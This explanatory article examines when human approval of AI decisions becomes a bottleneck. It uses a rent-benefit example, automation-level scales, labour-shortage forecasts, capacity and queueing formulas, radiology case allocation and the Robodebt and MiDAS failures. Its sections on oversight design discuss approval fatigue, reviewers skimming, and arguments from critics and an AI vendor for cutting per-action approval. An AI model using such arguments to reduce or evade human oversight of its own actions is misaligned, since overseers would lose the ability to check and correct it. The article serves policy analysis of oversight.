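# Human decision requirements and AI autonomy: when human oversight becomes a bottleneck

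## What it means to require a human decision, and why labour shortages raise the question

A human decision requirement is a law, professional rule or policy under which a person must make or approve a decision before it takes effect. Such requirements are much older than artificial intelligence, but they have become contentious because software can now prepare many of the decisions that people then approve. Critics argue that the human step limits what AI can contribute where workers are scarce, while defenders argue that decisions with serious effects on people must stay with people.

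Suppose a claimant applies to a benefit office for help with her rent. An AI system reads the form, fetches her earnings and tenancy records, works out what the rules allow and drafts a decision. The decision takes effect only when an official has read the draft and signed it, so drafts pile up when the official is ill. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that the AI's output has no effect until a person acts on it.

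The office could run the same software differently. It could let decisions go out as the system makes them, while an official watches and steps in when something looks wrong. This arrangement is called having a human on the loop. If the official does nothing, the claimant gets the system's decision, whereas with a human in the loop she would get no decision. The office could also let decisions go out unwatched and check them after they take effect, by sample, by audit or on appeal. Such a review can reverse a wrong refusal, but the claimant will already have spent weeks without the money.

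Writers do not use these labels consistently. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that a typical definition of the human in the loop, which asks only for human input "at some level", is too vague to mean anything in practice. They trace the metaphor to early engineering work on remote control, where the loop was a real circuit that carried sensor readings to an operator and commands back to the machine. A rent decision has no such circuit, and they worry that the phrase lets a vendor suggest oversight without explaining what the person does.

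*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) distinguishes the human in the loop from a "human in command", who keeps final authority over the system, but in its clinical-trial examples of both, a researcher reviews the AI's output and then confirms or changes it. Its example of a human on the loop is clearer. Software processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and refers to a person the ones it cannot code or whose seriousness is in doubt. Passing a case to a person because it is uncertain, unusual or serious is called escalation.

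So far the AI has produced one document per claim, but an AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using software tools or machines. In *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of slides on the state of AI policy, Japan's Cabinet Office contrasts agents with chat systems, which a person prompts for each task. With an agent, the person sets the goal and the system works through the tasks. In the benefit office an agent might write to an employer about a missing payslip, query the tax authority, recalculate the award, issue the letter and start the payment. If only the final decision needs a signature, the official approves once per claim. Under per-action approval, the strictest human decision requirement, a person approves every action, so a claim that takes a dozen steps needs a dozen approvals.

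AI in the benefit office can be called socially embedded, meaning that it acts inside services people depend on, such as clinics, care homes, roads and workplaces. Its errors affect people who did not choose the software and often cannot go elsewhere.

### Autonomy by degrees

Whether a machine "decides" is seldom a yes-or-no question. In a 1978 report on controlling undersea vehicles, the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels at which a person and a computer can share a decision. The table below lists the levels in simplified wording and applies each one to the rent claim.

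| Level | What the computer does | The rent claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | The official works from the paper file |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The software lists every award the rules permit |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shortlists two or three awards |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends an amount; the official writes and sends the decision |
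| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It drafts the decision and sends it once the official signs |
| 6 | Gives the person limited time for a veto, then acts | The decision goes out after two days unless the official stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The official receives notice of every decision sent |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The official can look a decision up |
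| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The software reports the cases it selects |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | The official hears nothing |

The office in the example runs at level 5. A human decision requirement allows level 5 but rules out level 6 and above, because at those levels a decision takes effect if the official does nothing. Levels 6 and 7 correspond roughly to a human on the loop, although at level 7 the official learns of a refusal only after it has gone out. Above level 7, the only check left is review after the fact, and at level 10 someone other than the official has to start that review.

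The scale measures little beyond who holds the initiative. An official who spends an hour on the file and one who signs in five seconds both work at level 5. The level is also the same whether the official forms a view before opening the draft or reads the draft first, though Wilson and colleagues list that order as one of the things a designer has to decide.

A single number is also inadequate because one system can automate some parts of a job completely and others hardly at all. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting) and gave each its own level. In the benefit office, the AI fetches records without asking anyone, so the gathering is almost fully automatic, as is the analysis that turns those records into an income figure. The decision sits at level 5. Once the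 official has signed, the system automatically sends the letter and starts the payment, which is the action.

The signature thus governs one of the four functions, and the official signs on the basis of material that the gathering and analysis have already shaped. If the system fetched last year's earnings instead of this year's, the draft will still look correct, and reading it more slowly will not reveal the error. To check it thoroughly, the official would have to go back to the records and redo by hand some of the work that the AI had taken over.

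Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed criteria for choosing a level of automation rather than recommending one level for everything. Designers would first judge a level by its effects on the person, such as workload, awareness of the situation, loss of skill and complacency. Complacency is closely related to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Designers would then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong outcome would be.

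### Where the requirements come from

Human decision requirements have four main origins:

- Professional licensing reserves acts such as diagnosis for people who hold a licence.
- Data protection and AI law, chiefly in the European Union, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and demands human oversight of high-risk systems.
- Older rules presuppose a person on site, for example a qualified engineer at a plant, because their drafters had no other way to keep watch.
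- Company policy may call for a manager's signature on any loan or refund above a set sum.

Where the requirement comes from affects how easily it can be changed. A company can rewrite its own policy quickly, while changing a licensing rule usually takes a legislature or a professional body. The origin also affects what the signature is for. Wilson and colleagues point out that some legal protections apply only to decisions a machine makes alone, which gives an organisation a reason to add a person who decides in name only. An official's signature added for that reason benefits the office more than the claimant.

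### The shortage of workers

These requirements would be less of a problem if officials, nurses and care workers were plentiful. An official who needs ten minutes to read a draft properly can sign 48 in an eight-hour day, however fast the software writes them. If the office cannot hire more officials, reading time limits how many claimants get an answer. Approval also makes people wait, and Kandikatla and Radeljić, who favour oversight in proportion to risk, accept that in a medical emergency the delay may itself be a hindrance.

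Japan's labour shortage is acute. The Cabinet Office reports that the working-age population outside Tokyo shrank by about 15 million, roughly a fifth, over thirty years. This official count does not measure unfilled work. Private forecasts of the future labour shortage rest on quite different assumptions.

Persol Research and Consulting and Chuo University forecast that Japan will be short of 17.75 million working hours a day in 2035, equivalent to 3.84 million workers, as Jiji Press reported in *労働力、384万人不足 35年推計、働き方改革も影響* (2024). They expect the number of people in work to rise from 67.47 million in 2023 to 71.22 million, as more women, older people and foreigners take jobs. They still forecast a shortage because they expect annual hours per worker to fall by 8.8%. The estimate also depends heavily on migration, since the shortage rises to 7.61 million if only Japanese workers are counted.

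In *AIは誰の仕事を奪うのか* ("Whose Jobs Will AI Take?"), a study for the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, Hoshino (2026) projects a shortage of about 15.7 million workers by 2050, relative to 2025, if AI does not spread.

Long-term care is one service that is already short of workers. According to Mizuho Bank's *介護* (2025), a report on the care sector, employers in home-visit care had 14.14 openings for every applicant in fiscal 2023, and the number of care workers fell that year for the first time on record. The bank expects the number of people using care services to grow from 7.17 million in 2023 to 9.32 million in 2040. If the workforce cannot grow, each worker will have to provide 30% more care.

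The largest figure outside Japan is for health workers. In *Health workforce strategy & global governance processes*, the World Health Organization projects a shortage of 11 million by 2030, compared with a current workforce of more than 70 million. Its 2016 strategy projected a shortage of 18 million and its 2022 estimate was 10 million, so the latest figure reverses part of the earlier improvement. The 2016 figure measured the shortfall, mainly in low- and middle-income countries, against what universal health coverage and the UN's development goals would require. This differs from the number of vacancies, because a country can lack thousands of nurses and have no budget for the posts.

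As a guide to how much of such a gap AI could fill, the Cabinet Office cites a January 2025 report by Mizuho Research & Technologies, a private research firm. It puts the potential saving from robots, self-driving vehicles and AI together at an average of 17.2% of working time in Japan, equivalent to about 12 million workers. The Cabinet Office slide doesn't give a date, a rate of adoption or the number of decisions people would still check. Japan had 67.47 million people in work in 2023, and 17.2% of that is 11.6 million. The 12 million figure therefore appears to be the sum of partial time savings in jobs across the whole economy, and saving a sixth of a worker's time does not free that worker to fill another job.

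The Cabinet Office expects the freed labour to move into occupations that remain short of workers. Hoshino's results suggest how large that shift would be. With software AI in wide use, Hoshino projects a surplus of 8.2 million workers in 2050, concentrated in clerical work, and a shortage of 5.5 million in care, construction and other hands-on jobs. If that is right, dropping the signature requirement in the benefit office would mostly free clerical workers, who will already be in surplus. It would relieve the care homes only if some clerks retrained or fewer young people became clerks. In hands-on work, the bottleneck is more likely to be the requirement to keep a qualified person on the premises.

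These estimates also depend on the speed of adoption. *AI活用で日本経済はどう変わるのか？* (Tamura, Yamaguchi et al., 2026), a Daiwa Institute of Research report on how AI will change Japan's economy, estimates that generative AI would add 0.5 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. Adding physical AI, which does physical tasks through robots and other machines, raises the gain to 0.9 points, and faster uptake raises it to 1.5. Rules requiring human approval plausibly affect uptake, but none of these figures, including the 12 million, isolates their effect.

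The workplaces with the strongest reason to reduce human review, those short of labour, may also have the least prepared reviewers. In Japan, 30% of AI users said their company had trained them to work with AI, the lowest share among the eight countries compared in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Japan*. Those at companies short of labour were less likely than others to have any resources for learning to work with AI.

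### What the dispute turns on

Part of the disagreement is moral, and measurement will not settle it. Someone may think a claimant is owed a decision by a person even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. But most of the argument depends on three empirical questions.

An official's review protects claimants if the official regularly catches errors such as wrongful refusals, but it only takes up time if the official signs whatever the system drafts.

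The human step takes little labour if the reviewer only glances at a draft, but if the reviewer reopens the file, it can take nearly as much as deciding the claim from scratch. In that case the AI has saved the office very little work.

An office that no longer requires a person to sign off on decisions needs another reason to trust them, which raises the question of whether an AI system's reliability can be shown. A good average on past claims may not be enough, because a new claim may be of a kind the system has rarely seen.

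## The case against requiring approval of every AI action

Critics of universal approval usually accept that people should oversee AI systems, but they object to spending scarce human time on every case, or every step of every case, however low the risk.

### The limit on capacity

Suppose a worker without AI needs time h to handle a case. With AI, a person needs time v to review one. The review rate, r, is the share of cases that a person checks before they take effect. An average case then uses r × v of staff time, so for a fixed staff

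maximum gain in cases handled = h / (r × v)

An official in the benefit office takes 10 minutes to read a draft. If deciding a claim from scratch used to take 30 minutes, an official who reviews every draft can handle at most three times as many claims as before. If officials review only one claim in five, the average claim takes two minutes of their time, and the limit rises to 15 times as many claims as before, or 240 a day for each official.

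The formula does not include the AI's speed or accuracy. More accurate software raises the cap above 3 only if it lets officials review faster or less often. The office soon stops gaining from better AI if a rule fixes the review rate at 100%.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that staff spend the whole day reviewing, that unreviewed claims take up no staff time, and that correcting a bad draft takes no longer than approving a good one. It also assumes that the claims sent to an official are no harder than the rest. If the software escalates the hardest fifth and each of those takes the full 30 minutes, the average across all claims is six minutes and the limit falls from 15 to 5.

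Per-action approval lowers the limit much further. If a claim takes an agent a dozen steps and each approval takes two minutes, the official spends 24 minutes on a claim that used to take 30, so the limit falls to 1.25. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that write software, describes how the burden of reviewing every action in equal depth tends to grow in proportion to the number of actions until reviewers skim, queues stall or teams weaken the check. Each case then gets less scrutiny, even though all cases still appear to get the same amount as before.

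Hiring more reviewers is only a limited remedy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which examines how to govern AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, points out that new reviewers add capacity linearly at best, while their workload can compound. If the number of drafts doubles every year, the office has to double its staff every year. But *Flow-by-Flow* confines this argument to settings where anyone can submit material. When a fixed medical staff uses AI for diagnosis, the volume depends on a caseload that the hospital controls, and better tools for reviewers may be enough to keep up. The benefit office could be in the same position. If claims double, a threefold gain in capacity is enough to clear them all while an official still reads every draft.

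### Waiting time

Even where demand stays below the cap, claims may wait a long time, because they do not arrive evenly. The simplest queueing formula assumes a single reviewer, random arrivals and review times that vary randomly around an average:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

An official who needs 10 minutes per draft can clear 6 an hour. If 5 drafts arrive each hour, each spends an average of one hour waiting and being reviewed. That average rises to three hours and twenty minutes at 5.7 drafts an hour, and to ten hours at 5.9. If 6 or more arrive each hour, the queue grows without limit.

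The delay climbs so steeply because a reviewer can't use idle time to review drafts that haven't arrived yet. If no drafts arrive between nine and ten o'clock and eight come in at eleven, most of the eight have to wait. An official working close to capacity has little free time to clear such a backlog. To return drafts within an hour on average, the office has to limit arrivals to 5 an hour per official. Each official decided 2 an hour before AI, so the usable gain is 2.5 times, compared with the 3 times the capacity formula allowed. Several officials sharing one queue would do somewhat better, but their delays would also rise sharply near full capacity.

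*SARC* (2026), a framework for building controls into AI agents, applies a version of this calculation with several operators to the actions an agent escalates. It compares the expected wait with the period in which someone can still undo the action without mounting costs. If the wait is longer, human oversight has failed even though a person is formally in the loop, and *SARC* requires the system to treat the action as refused. That default is sensible for a payment that can go out tomorrow, but if a tenant needs the money before a court hearing in the morning, refusal causes the harm the payment was meant to prevent.

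Congestion also changes how people review. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), every extra minute spent on one AI output delays all the tasks behind it, so reviewers with a long queue become more selective about what they check. A rule requiring review of every output forbids this selectivity, but officials can still read each draft less carefully. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests pile up, and finds that escalating everything can be less safe than escalating less. Excessive escalation causes delay even without fatigue in the model in *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which assumes that reviewers' work is perfect and constant.

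### Why the reviewers are in short supply

Reviewers usually need to know what the right answer would look like to catch a mistake, so the people who can check an AI's work are often the people who could have done it themselves. Licensing rules can require this. If only a radiologist may diagnose from a scan, only a radiologist may approve the AI's diagnosis. A hospital that buys the software because it lacks radiologists would still need them to approve every diagnosis.

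Radiology already faces this kind of pressure. Nancy Pham, a neuroradiologist at Stanford, said at the 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America that a "large and unsustainable imaging volume" was outpacing the global supply of radiologists, as Keen reported for *Healthcare in Europe*.

Some work is much easier to check than to do. A mathematician can confirm that a proof is correct without knowing how the software found it. In such cases v is tiny compared with h, and reviewing everything takes little time. The rent claim falls somewhere in between, because an official can confirm the arithmetic in a minute but needs longer to check the records behind it.

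### Human checking as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model a whole economy in which human checking is the main constraint. Each task has a cost to automate, which falls as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. It also has a cost to verify:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time before events reveal whether an output was right. It is milliseconds for a program that fails to compile and years for a venture capital investment. Experience is in the denominator because an expert can often judge an output before the outcome is known. A firm can safely hand a task to AI if automating it costs less than a worker's wage and verifying it costs less than the firm's budget for checking. Cheaper computing helps more tasks meet the first condition but not the second, so there is a growing amount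 of work that AI can do cheaply but firms can't afford to check.

Experience may also become scarcer, because people gain it by doing routine work, which AI takes over first. In the simplified version of the model, the long-run stock of experience equals the time spent on routine work and practice, divided by the rate at which skills fade. If AI halves that time, the stock eventually halves too, and the cost of verifying each task doubles if wages stay the same. Catalini and colleagues call this the "missing junior loop" and suggest simulated practice as a partial remedy.

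Catalini and colleagues conclude that checking cannot keep up with the volume of AI work, so rationing and sampling are inevitable. Critics of universal approval can cite that conclusion, but the researchers do not argue for dropping review. They treat unverified AI work as a hidden debt that firms run up at everyone else's expense, and they want liability rules that push firms to spend more on checking. They also warn against using AI to check AI, since both systems may have the same blind spots.

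The result depends heavily on the production equation's assumption that only verified AI work adds to output, while unverified work adds nothing and can drain resources. Under that assumption, human checking is bound to be the limiting input. Yet a correct rent decision is worth the same to the claimant whether or not an official has read it, and if most unchecked decisions are correct, the model understates what AI could contribute without review. The model also doesn't distinguish approval before a decision takes effect from an audit a month later, so it supports investing in inspection but doesn't show which kind.

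### AI that may act and AI that may only advise

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models restrictions on autonomy by comparing an economy in which AI can work independently with one in which it can only advise people, "for technological or regulatory reasons".

People in the model differ in knowledge, measured as the share of problems they can solve. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt tasks and take the problems they cannot solve to more knowledgeable "solvers". Every request takes some of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. If a request takes half as long as a task and workers solve 60% of problems themselves, five workers fill the solver's day, because every five tasks they attempt produce two requests, which together take the solver as long as one task takes a worker.

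In this economy, AI is a supply of agents that all have the same fixed level of knowledge. Autonomous agents can be workers or solvers, while non-autonomous agents can only be solvers, so each needs a human worker to advise. Total output is strictly higher with autonomous AI because non-autonomous AI leaves some computing power idle for lack of human workers to advise.

The two arrangements also benefit different people.

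| Group | AI that may only advise | Autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Least knowledgeable people | Gain if the AI is good enough to be worth consulting, and gain more than they would from autonomous AI | Lose if the AI is basic; gain if it is capable enough |
| Most knowledgeable people | May gain or lose | Gain, and earn more than with advisory AI |
| Owners of computing power | Earn nothing, since idle capacity drives its price to zero | Earn rent |

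Advisory AI helps junior employees solve hard problems without competing for their jobs, while autonomous AI can take those jobs and gives experts a large supply of cheap workers to direct. According to Ide and Talamàs, a regulator who limits autonomy therefore gives up some output to reduce inequality. Someone who cares most about the lowest-paid workers could read the model as an argument for keeping the restriction.

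These results assume that computing power is abundant relative to human time, which is why some of it goes unused when AI can only advise. They also assume that firms have at most two layers and that there is always more work to pursue, so nobody is unemployed. The most knowledgeable people gain only if AI cannot solve every problem, and they lose if it can.

How this model treats mistakes matters most for a dispute about approval. When a worker or an AI agent fails at a task, the task produces nothing and no one is hurt. Human checks therefore have no harm to prevent, so the model can show only the drawbacks of a restriction.

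The model's restriction to advisory AI is also stricter than requiring an official to sign off on the AI's work. Advisory AI is close to level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the software recommends and the official does the work. When an office signs finished drafts, the AI already does much of what the model counts as autonomous work. The model's autonomous economy also includes firms in which AI handles routine tasks and people take the problems it cannot solve, which is a form of escalation. The model's results therefore support escalation over a ban on independent AI work, but they do not compare escalation with approving every case.

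### Dividing the work in radiology

The most developed proposal for a single profession comes from Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research. In a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, they argued that AI and radiologists should have separate responsibilities. In the usual arrangement, both read the same image. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that this "assistive" model often underperforms because radiologists sometimes defer too much to the software and sometimes dismiss its correct findings.

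RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) summarises the three arrangements they propose:

- AI goes first, for example by assembling the patient's history from medical records, and the radiologist then interprets the image.
- The radiologist goes first, and AI then writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- The department allocates cases by complexity and clarity. AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

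Only case allocation lets people review fewer than 100% of cases. For example, a screening system might clear normal scans by itself and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a review of ways to combine AI with human readers, describes experiments in which software cleared between 20% and 70% of examinations. If the remaining scans took no longer to read than before, the same radiologists could cover 1.25 times as many women when software cleared 20%, and 3.3 times as many when it cleared 70%. The remaining scans are likely to be harder, so the real gain would be smaller.

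Rajpurkar and Topol are more cautious than the phrase "handled entirely by AI" might suggest. Rajpurkar says current evidence favours neither full automation nor fully integrated assistance. Both want pilot programmes with openly shared results, and a certification process for clinical AI. Rajpurkar said in 2025 that "we're not there yet" on general systems that could do the range of work expected of a senior medical resident. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, he co-founded the company a2z Radiology AI, so he also has a commercial interest in the question.

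The evidence on letting AI clear normal scans is a problem for the proposal. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review of 21 studies, found that AI performed most consistently as a supervised second reader or a triage tool. The review advises against relying on a negative AI result alone to exclude a significant finding, because the software is less sensitive to subtle abnormalities. Yet case allocation saves the most labour when AI clears scans on that basis. The review's evidence is limited, since 18 of the studies were retrospective and only one was a randomised trial.

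Opponents of autonomous diagnosis use some of the same facts as Rajpurkar. *Beyond autonomy*, which argues that medicine needs AI "teammates" rather than AI doctors, cites a study in which experts deferred to the software even when their own first judgement had been right. Rajpurkar takes such deference as a reason to stop having doctors and AI do the same task, but *Beyond autonomy* responds to it by calling for a better-designed partnership between them.

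### Approval in software work

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, while those with around 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

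Anthropic interprets this as people shifting from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and concludes that "effective oversight doesn't require approving every action". It advises policymakers that rules requiring such approval "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", as quoted in the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Some security specialists have come to a similar view as companies prepare to run thousands of agents, according to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026).

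Anthropic sells agents and benefits if customers can run them with fewer stops. Its figures measure interruptions, which users may make because the agent is slow or because they want to do the next step themselves. The figures do not measure how many harmful actions went unnoticed. Programming is also a favourable case for running agents with fewer stops, since developers can often test code and restore an earlier version.

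One compromise is to have the user approve a plan instead of each action. Anthropic added a mode in which Claude Code lists its intended steps and the user approves or edits them before work begins. In the benefit office, this would replace a dozen approvals with one. But the official would be approving "fetch earnings and recalculate" before the system had fetched anything, so this approval wouldn't catch the error if the system then retrieved last year's figures.

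### People who wait or go without

Critics also argue that a required review can harm the people it is meant to protect. Leaving a claim unread for two months causes hardship similar to wrongly refusing it, but nobody records the delay as an error. A wrongful refusal is easier to notice because the claimant gets a letter and can appeal.

Emergency medicine is a clear case of harm from delay. *Diagnostic accuracy of a commercially available deep-learning algorithm in supine chest radiographs*, a study of trauma patients, notes that software can interpret an X-ray almost instantly at any hour. Showing the result only to radiologists therefore makes it much less useful to the emergency doctor at the bedside. In the same study, however, the absence of a finding did not reliably rule out injury. This supports sending the doctor an immediate warning when the software detects something, but not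 an immediate all-clear when it detects nothing.

Where there is no one to do the review, critics say the fair comparison is between AI and no service. Let e be the share of AI decisions that are wrong, b the benefit of a right decision and c the harm of a wrong one, both measured against getting no decision at all. Unreviewed AI is better than nothing on average if

(1 − e) × b > e × c

If 5% of decisions are wrong, the condition holds as long as a wrong decision does less than 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. A claimant wrongly refused rent support may be roughly where she would have been with no decision, provided she can still appeal or apply again. But a patient wrongly told she doesn't have cancer may stop looking for a doctor, which would leave her worse off than with no decision. The condition also concerns averages, so it can hold even if the errors harm people who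 don't share in the benefits.

Comparing AI with no service is appropriate only where people would otherwise get no service. That is plausible in many of the countries that account for the WHO's projected shortage of 11 million health workers. In a benefit office, the alternative is more likely to be a human decision some weeks later or a larger budget for staff. What patients say they want may also depend on the alternative. HealthManagement reports strong opposition among patients to AI reading their scans without a radiologist's oversight, but people with no access to a radiologist could well answer differently.

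There is little direct evidence that unsupervised AI would leave unserved patients better off. None of the 21 studies in the systematic review of diagnostic radiology measured patient outcomes, so the claim is inferred from the AI's accuracy. Accuracy on images from well-equipped hospitals may not carry over to places that have no radiologist.

### How much the requirement covers

The main objection to the whole argument is that few rules require approval of every action. Claude Code's default setting does, but a company chose it and a user can turn it off. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known legal provision, is much looser. It requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and *SARC* interprets "effective" to mean that operators must be available when the system escalates something. An office could meet that standard while reviewing only a small share of actions.

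Under the capacity formula, the wording of a requirement can greatly affect capacity. The table is based on the rent claim, which took 30 minutes before AI, with an assumed refusal rate of 30%.

| What a person must approve | Staff time per claim | Maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 12 actions, at 2 minutes each | 24 minutes | 1.25 times |
| Every final decision, at 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 3 times |
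| The hardest fifth of claims, at 30 minutes | 6 minutes | 5 times |
| Refusals only, at 10 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 times |
| A random fifth of claims, at 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 15 times |

Critics have their strongest case against the rule in the first row, but that kind of rule is the rarest. A requirement for one human decision per case is much more common and still allows a threefold gain, so it restricts output only where the need for decisions has grown more than threefold. The formula does not cover requirements to keep a qualified person on the premises, because these limit how many sites can open, however few decisions the person makes.

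Many critics would settle for a narrower requirement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, suggests letting automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would review actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, and those where the system's confidence is low. It also proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation would have to slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Many defenders of human review could accept this scheme, and the debate would then be about which decisions people should review. For instance, an office can reverse a refusal of rent support on appeal, but not an eviction that happened in the meantime.

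Critics sometimes describe human approval as both a bottleneck and a formality, but in any one office each complaint weakens the other. If the official signs each draft after five seconds, productivity can still rise by a factor of up to 360, and abolishing the signature would save almost no labour. The case for abolishing it is strongest where reviewers read slowly and still miss most errors.

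## The case for human decisions where the stakes are high

Defenders of human decision requirements hold that a person should make or approve the decisions that can seriously hurt someone, even if the software is fast and usually right. Few want a person to approve every action of an AI system. They have five main arguments, each independent of the others. Most weaken as software improves, but the argument that people are owed a hearing would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

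### Facts outside the file

*Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), by the psychologist Paul Meehl, gives the classic example of a person knowing a decisive fact that a formula leaves out. A formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however good its record.

An official handling a benefit claim can discover relevant facts that are missing from the records. The tenancy record may list two adults, while an official who telephones the claimant learns that her husband left in March. Designers cannot supply an automated system with every fact that might matter, because they cannot list them all in advance. Records also go out of date fastest for people whose lives have suddenly changed, and many of those people are claiming benefits because of that change.

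Meehl himself doubted that people use this advantage well, since they tend to see broken legs where there are none. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies comparing the judgement of psychologists and doctors with a formula. The formula clearly did better in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with the rest close to a tie. These studies don't show how well a person catches errors when checking a machine's output.

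The argument also favours requiring officials to phone claimants in doubtful cases over requiring a signature in every case. An official who reads only the draft has no information that the system lacked. Her advantage comes from speaking to the claimant. An AI agent could make the same enquiry, although claimants may tell a person things they would not type into a form.

### One error in thousands of cases

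Suppose 100 officials decide 100 claims each, and each official has a 5% chance of misunderstanding a new rule. About five of them will, so around 500 of the 10,000 claimants get a wrong decision. Suppose instead that one AI system decides all the claims and also has a 5% chance of misunderstanding the rule. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 500, but the actual number will be either zero or 10,000.

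The officials' mistakes are also easier to notice, because their colleagues decide similar claims differently, whereas a single system repeats its mistakes across similar claims. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, 2022) adds that a job applicant whom one employer rejects for an arbitrary reason can try another, but if every employer uses the same software, they will all reject her for the same reason.

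However, a shared error can be easier to find and fix. If a system gets 5% of claims wrong, a random check of 60 claims has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Engineers can then correct the rule for everyone at once, whereas a manager has to find the five confused officials one by one. On this view, the risk of repeated error calls for sampling and a slow rollout, but doesn't require a person to read every draft.

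The reply assumes that whoever checks the sample will recognise an error and that the agency will stop when someone reports it. In two well-known cases, the agency had removed most human checking, and the errors continued for years.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

Robodebt was the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Before the scheme, staff compared tax records with the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency, Centrelink, and investigated about 20,000 mismatches a year. From 2016, software opened about 20,000 cases a week. It divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, by 26 and treated the result as what they had earned each fortnight.

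Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so she appeared to have earned that much while on benefits and failed to report it. The system sent her a request to explain. If she did not answer, or could not find her old payslips, it used the average and raised a debt against her.

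In 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. When the court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$751 million of this, which it repaid, and it dropped the remaining claims. It also paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay A$475 million more. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

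People had found the error much earlier. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against debts based on it. The department kept using averaging and did not appeal his rulings, which would have brought the question before a court. After-the-fact review had identified the flaw, but Carney's rulings bound the department only in the individual cases.

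Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The software compared claims with employers' records. When the two didn't match, it sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to online accounts they had stopped checking after finding work. If claimants missed the ten-day deadline, the software could find them guilty of fraud before anyone had looked at the case. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

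Michigan's unemployment agency later reviewed its fraud findings up to August 2015, and Robert Charette reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article for IEEE Spectrum. Of the 40,195 findings that the MiDAS software had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had some part. The state refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to a further $20 million settlement.

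The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that human involvement helped, although cases were not randomly assigned and staff may have handled a different kind of case. It also suggests that the help was far from sufficient. If an agency wrongly accuses people in 44% of its fraud findings, requiring an employee to sign off on each one will not solve the problem.

Both systems used crude rules. A clerk with a calculator could have applied Robodebt's averaging, and an official ordered to apply it would have signed the same wrong debts. The two cases therefore do not show how often a current AI system would misjudge a claim. A current model with the woman's payslips might well notice that she worked for only half the year. The cases are better evidence of how agencies use automation. Both agencies automated an accusation, left the accused to disprove it and removed the staff who might have noticed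 the errors, and an agency could do the same with much better software.

### Who answers for the decision

A claimant who loses her home because of a wrong decision will want to know who is to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. People are responsible for what they control, and to control something they must be able to foresee what will happen and change it. The maker of an ordinary machine determines how it will behave, but a learning machine changes its behaviour in use, so at some point neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Society must then either give up such machines or accept harms for which it cannot fairly blame anyone.

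A human decision requirement puts a named person behind each decision, but Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) suggests that this may not close the gap, because that person may have little control over what happens. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

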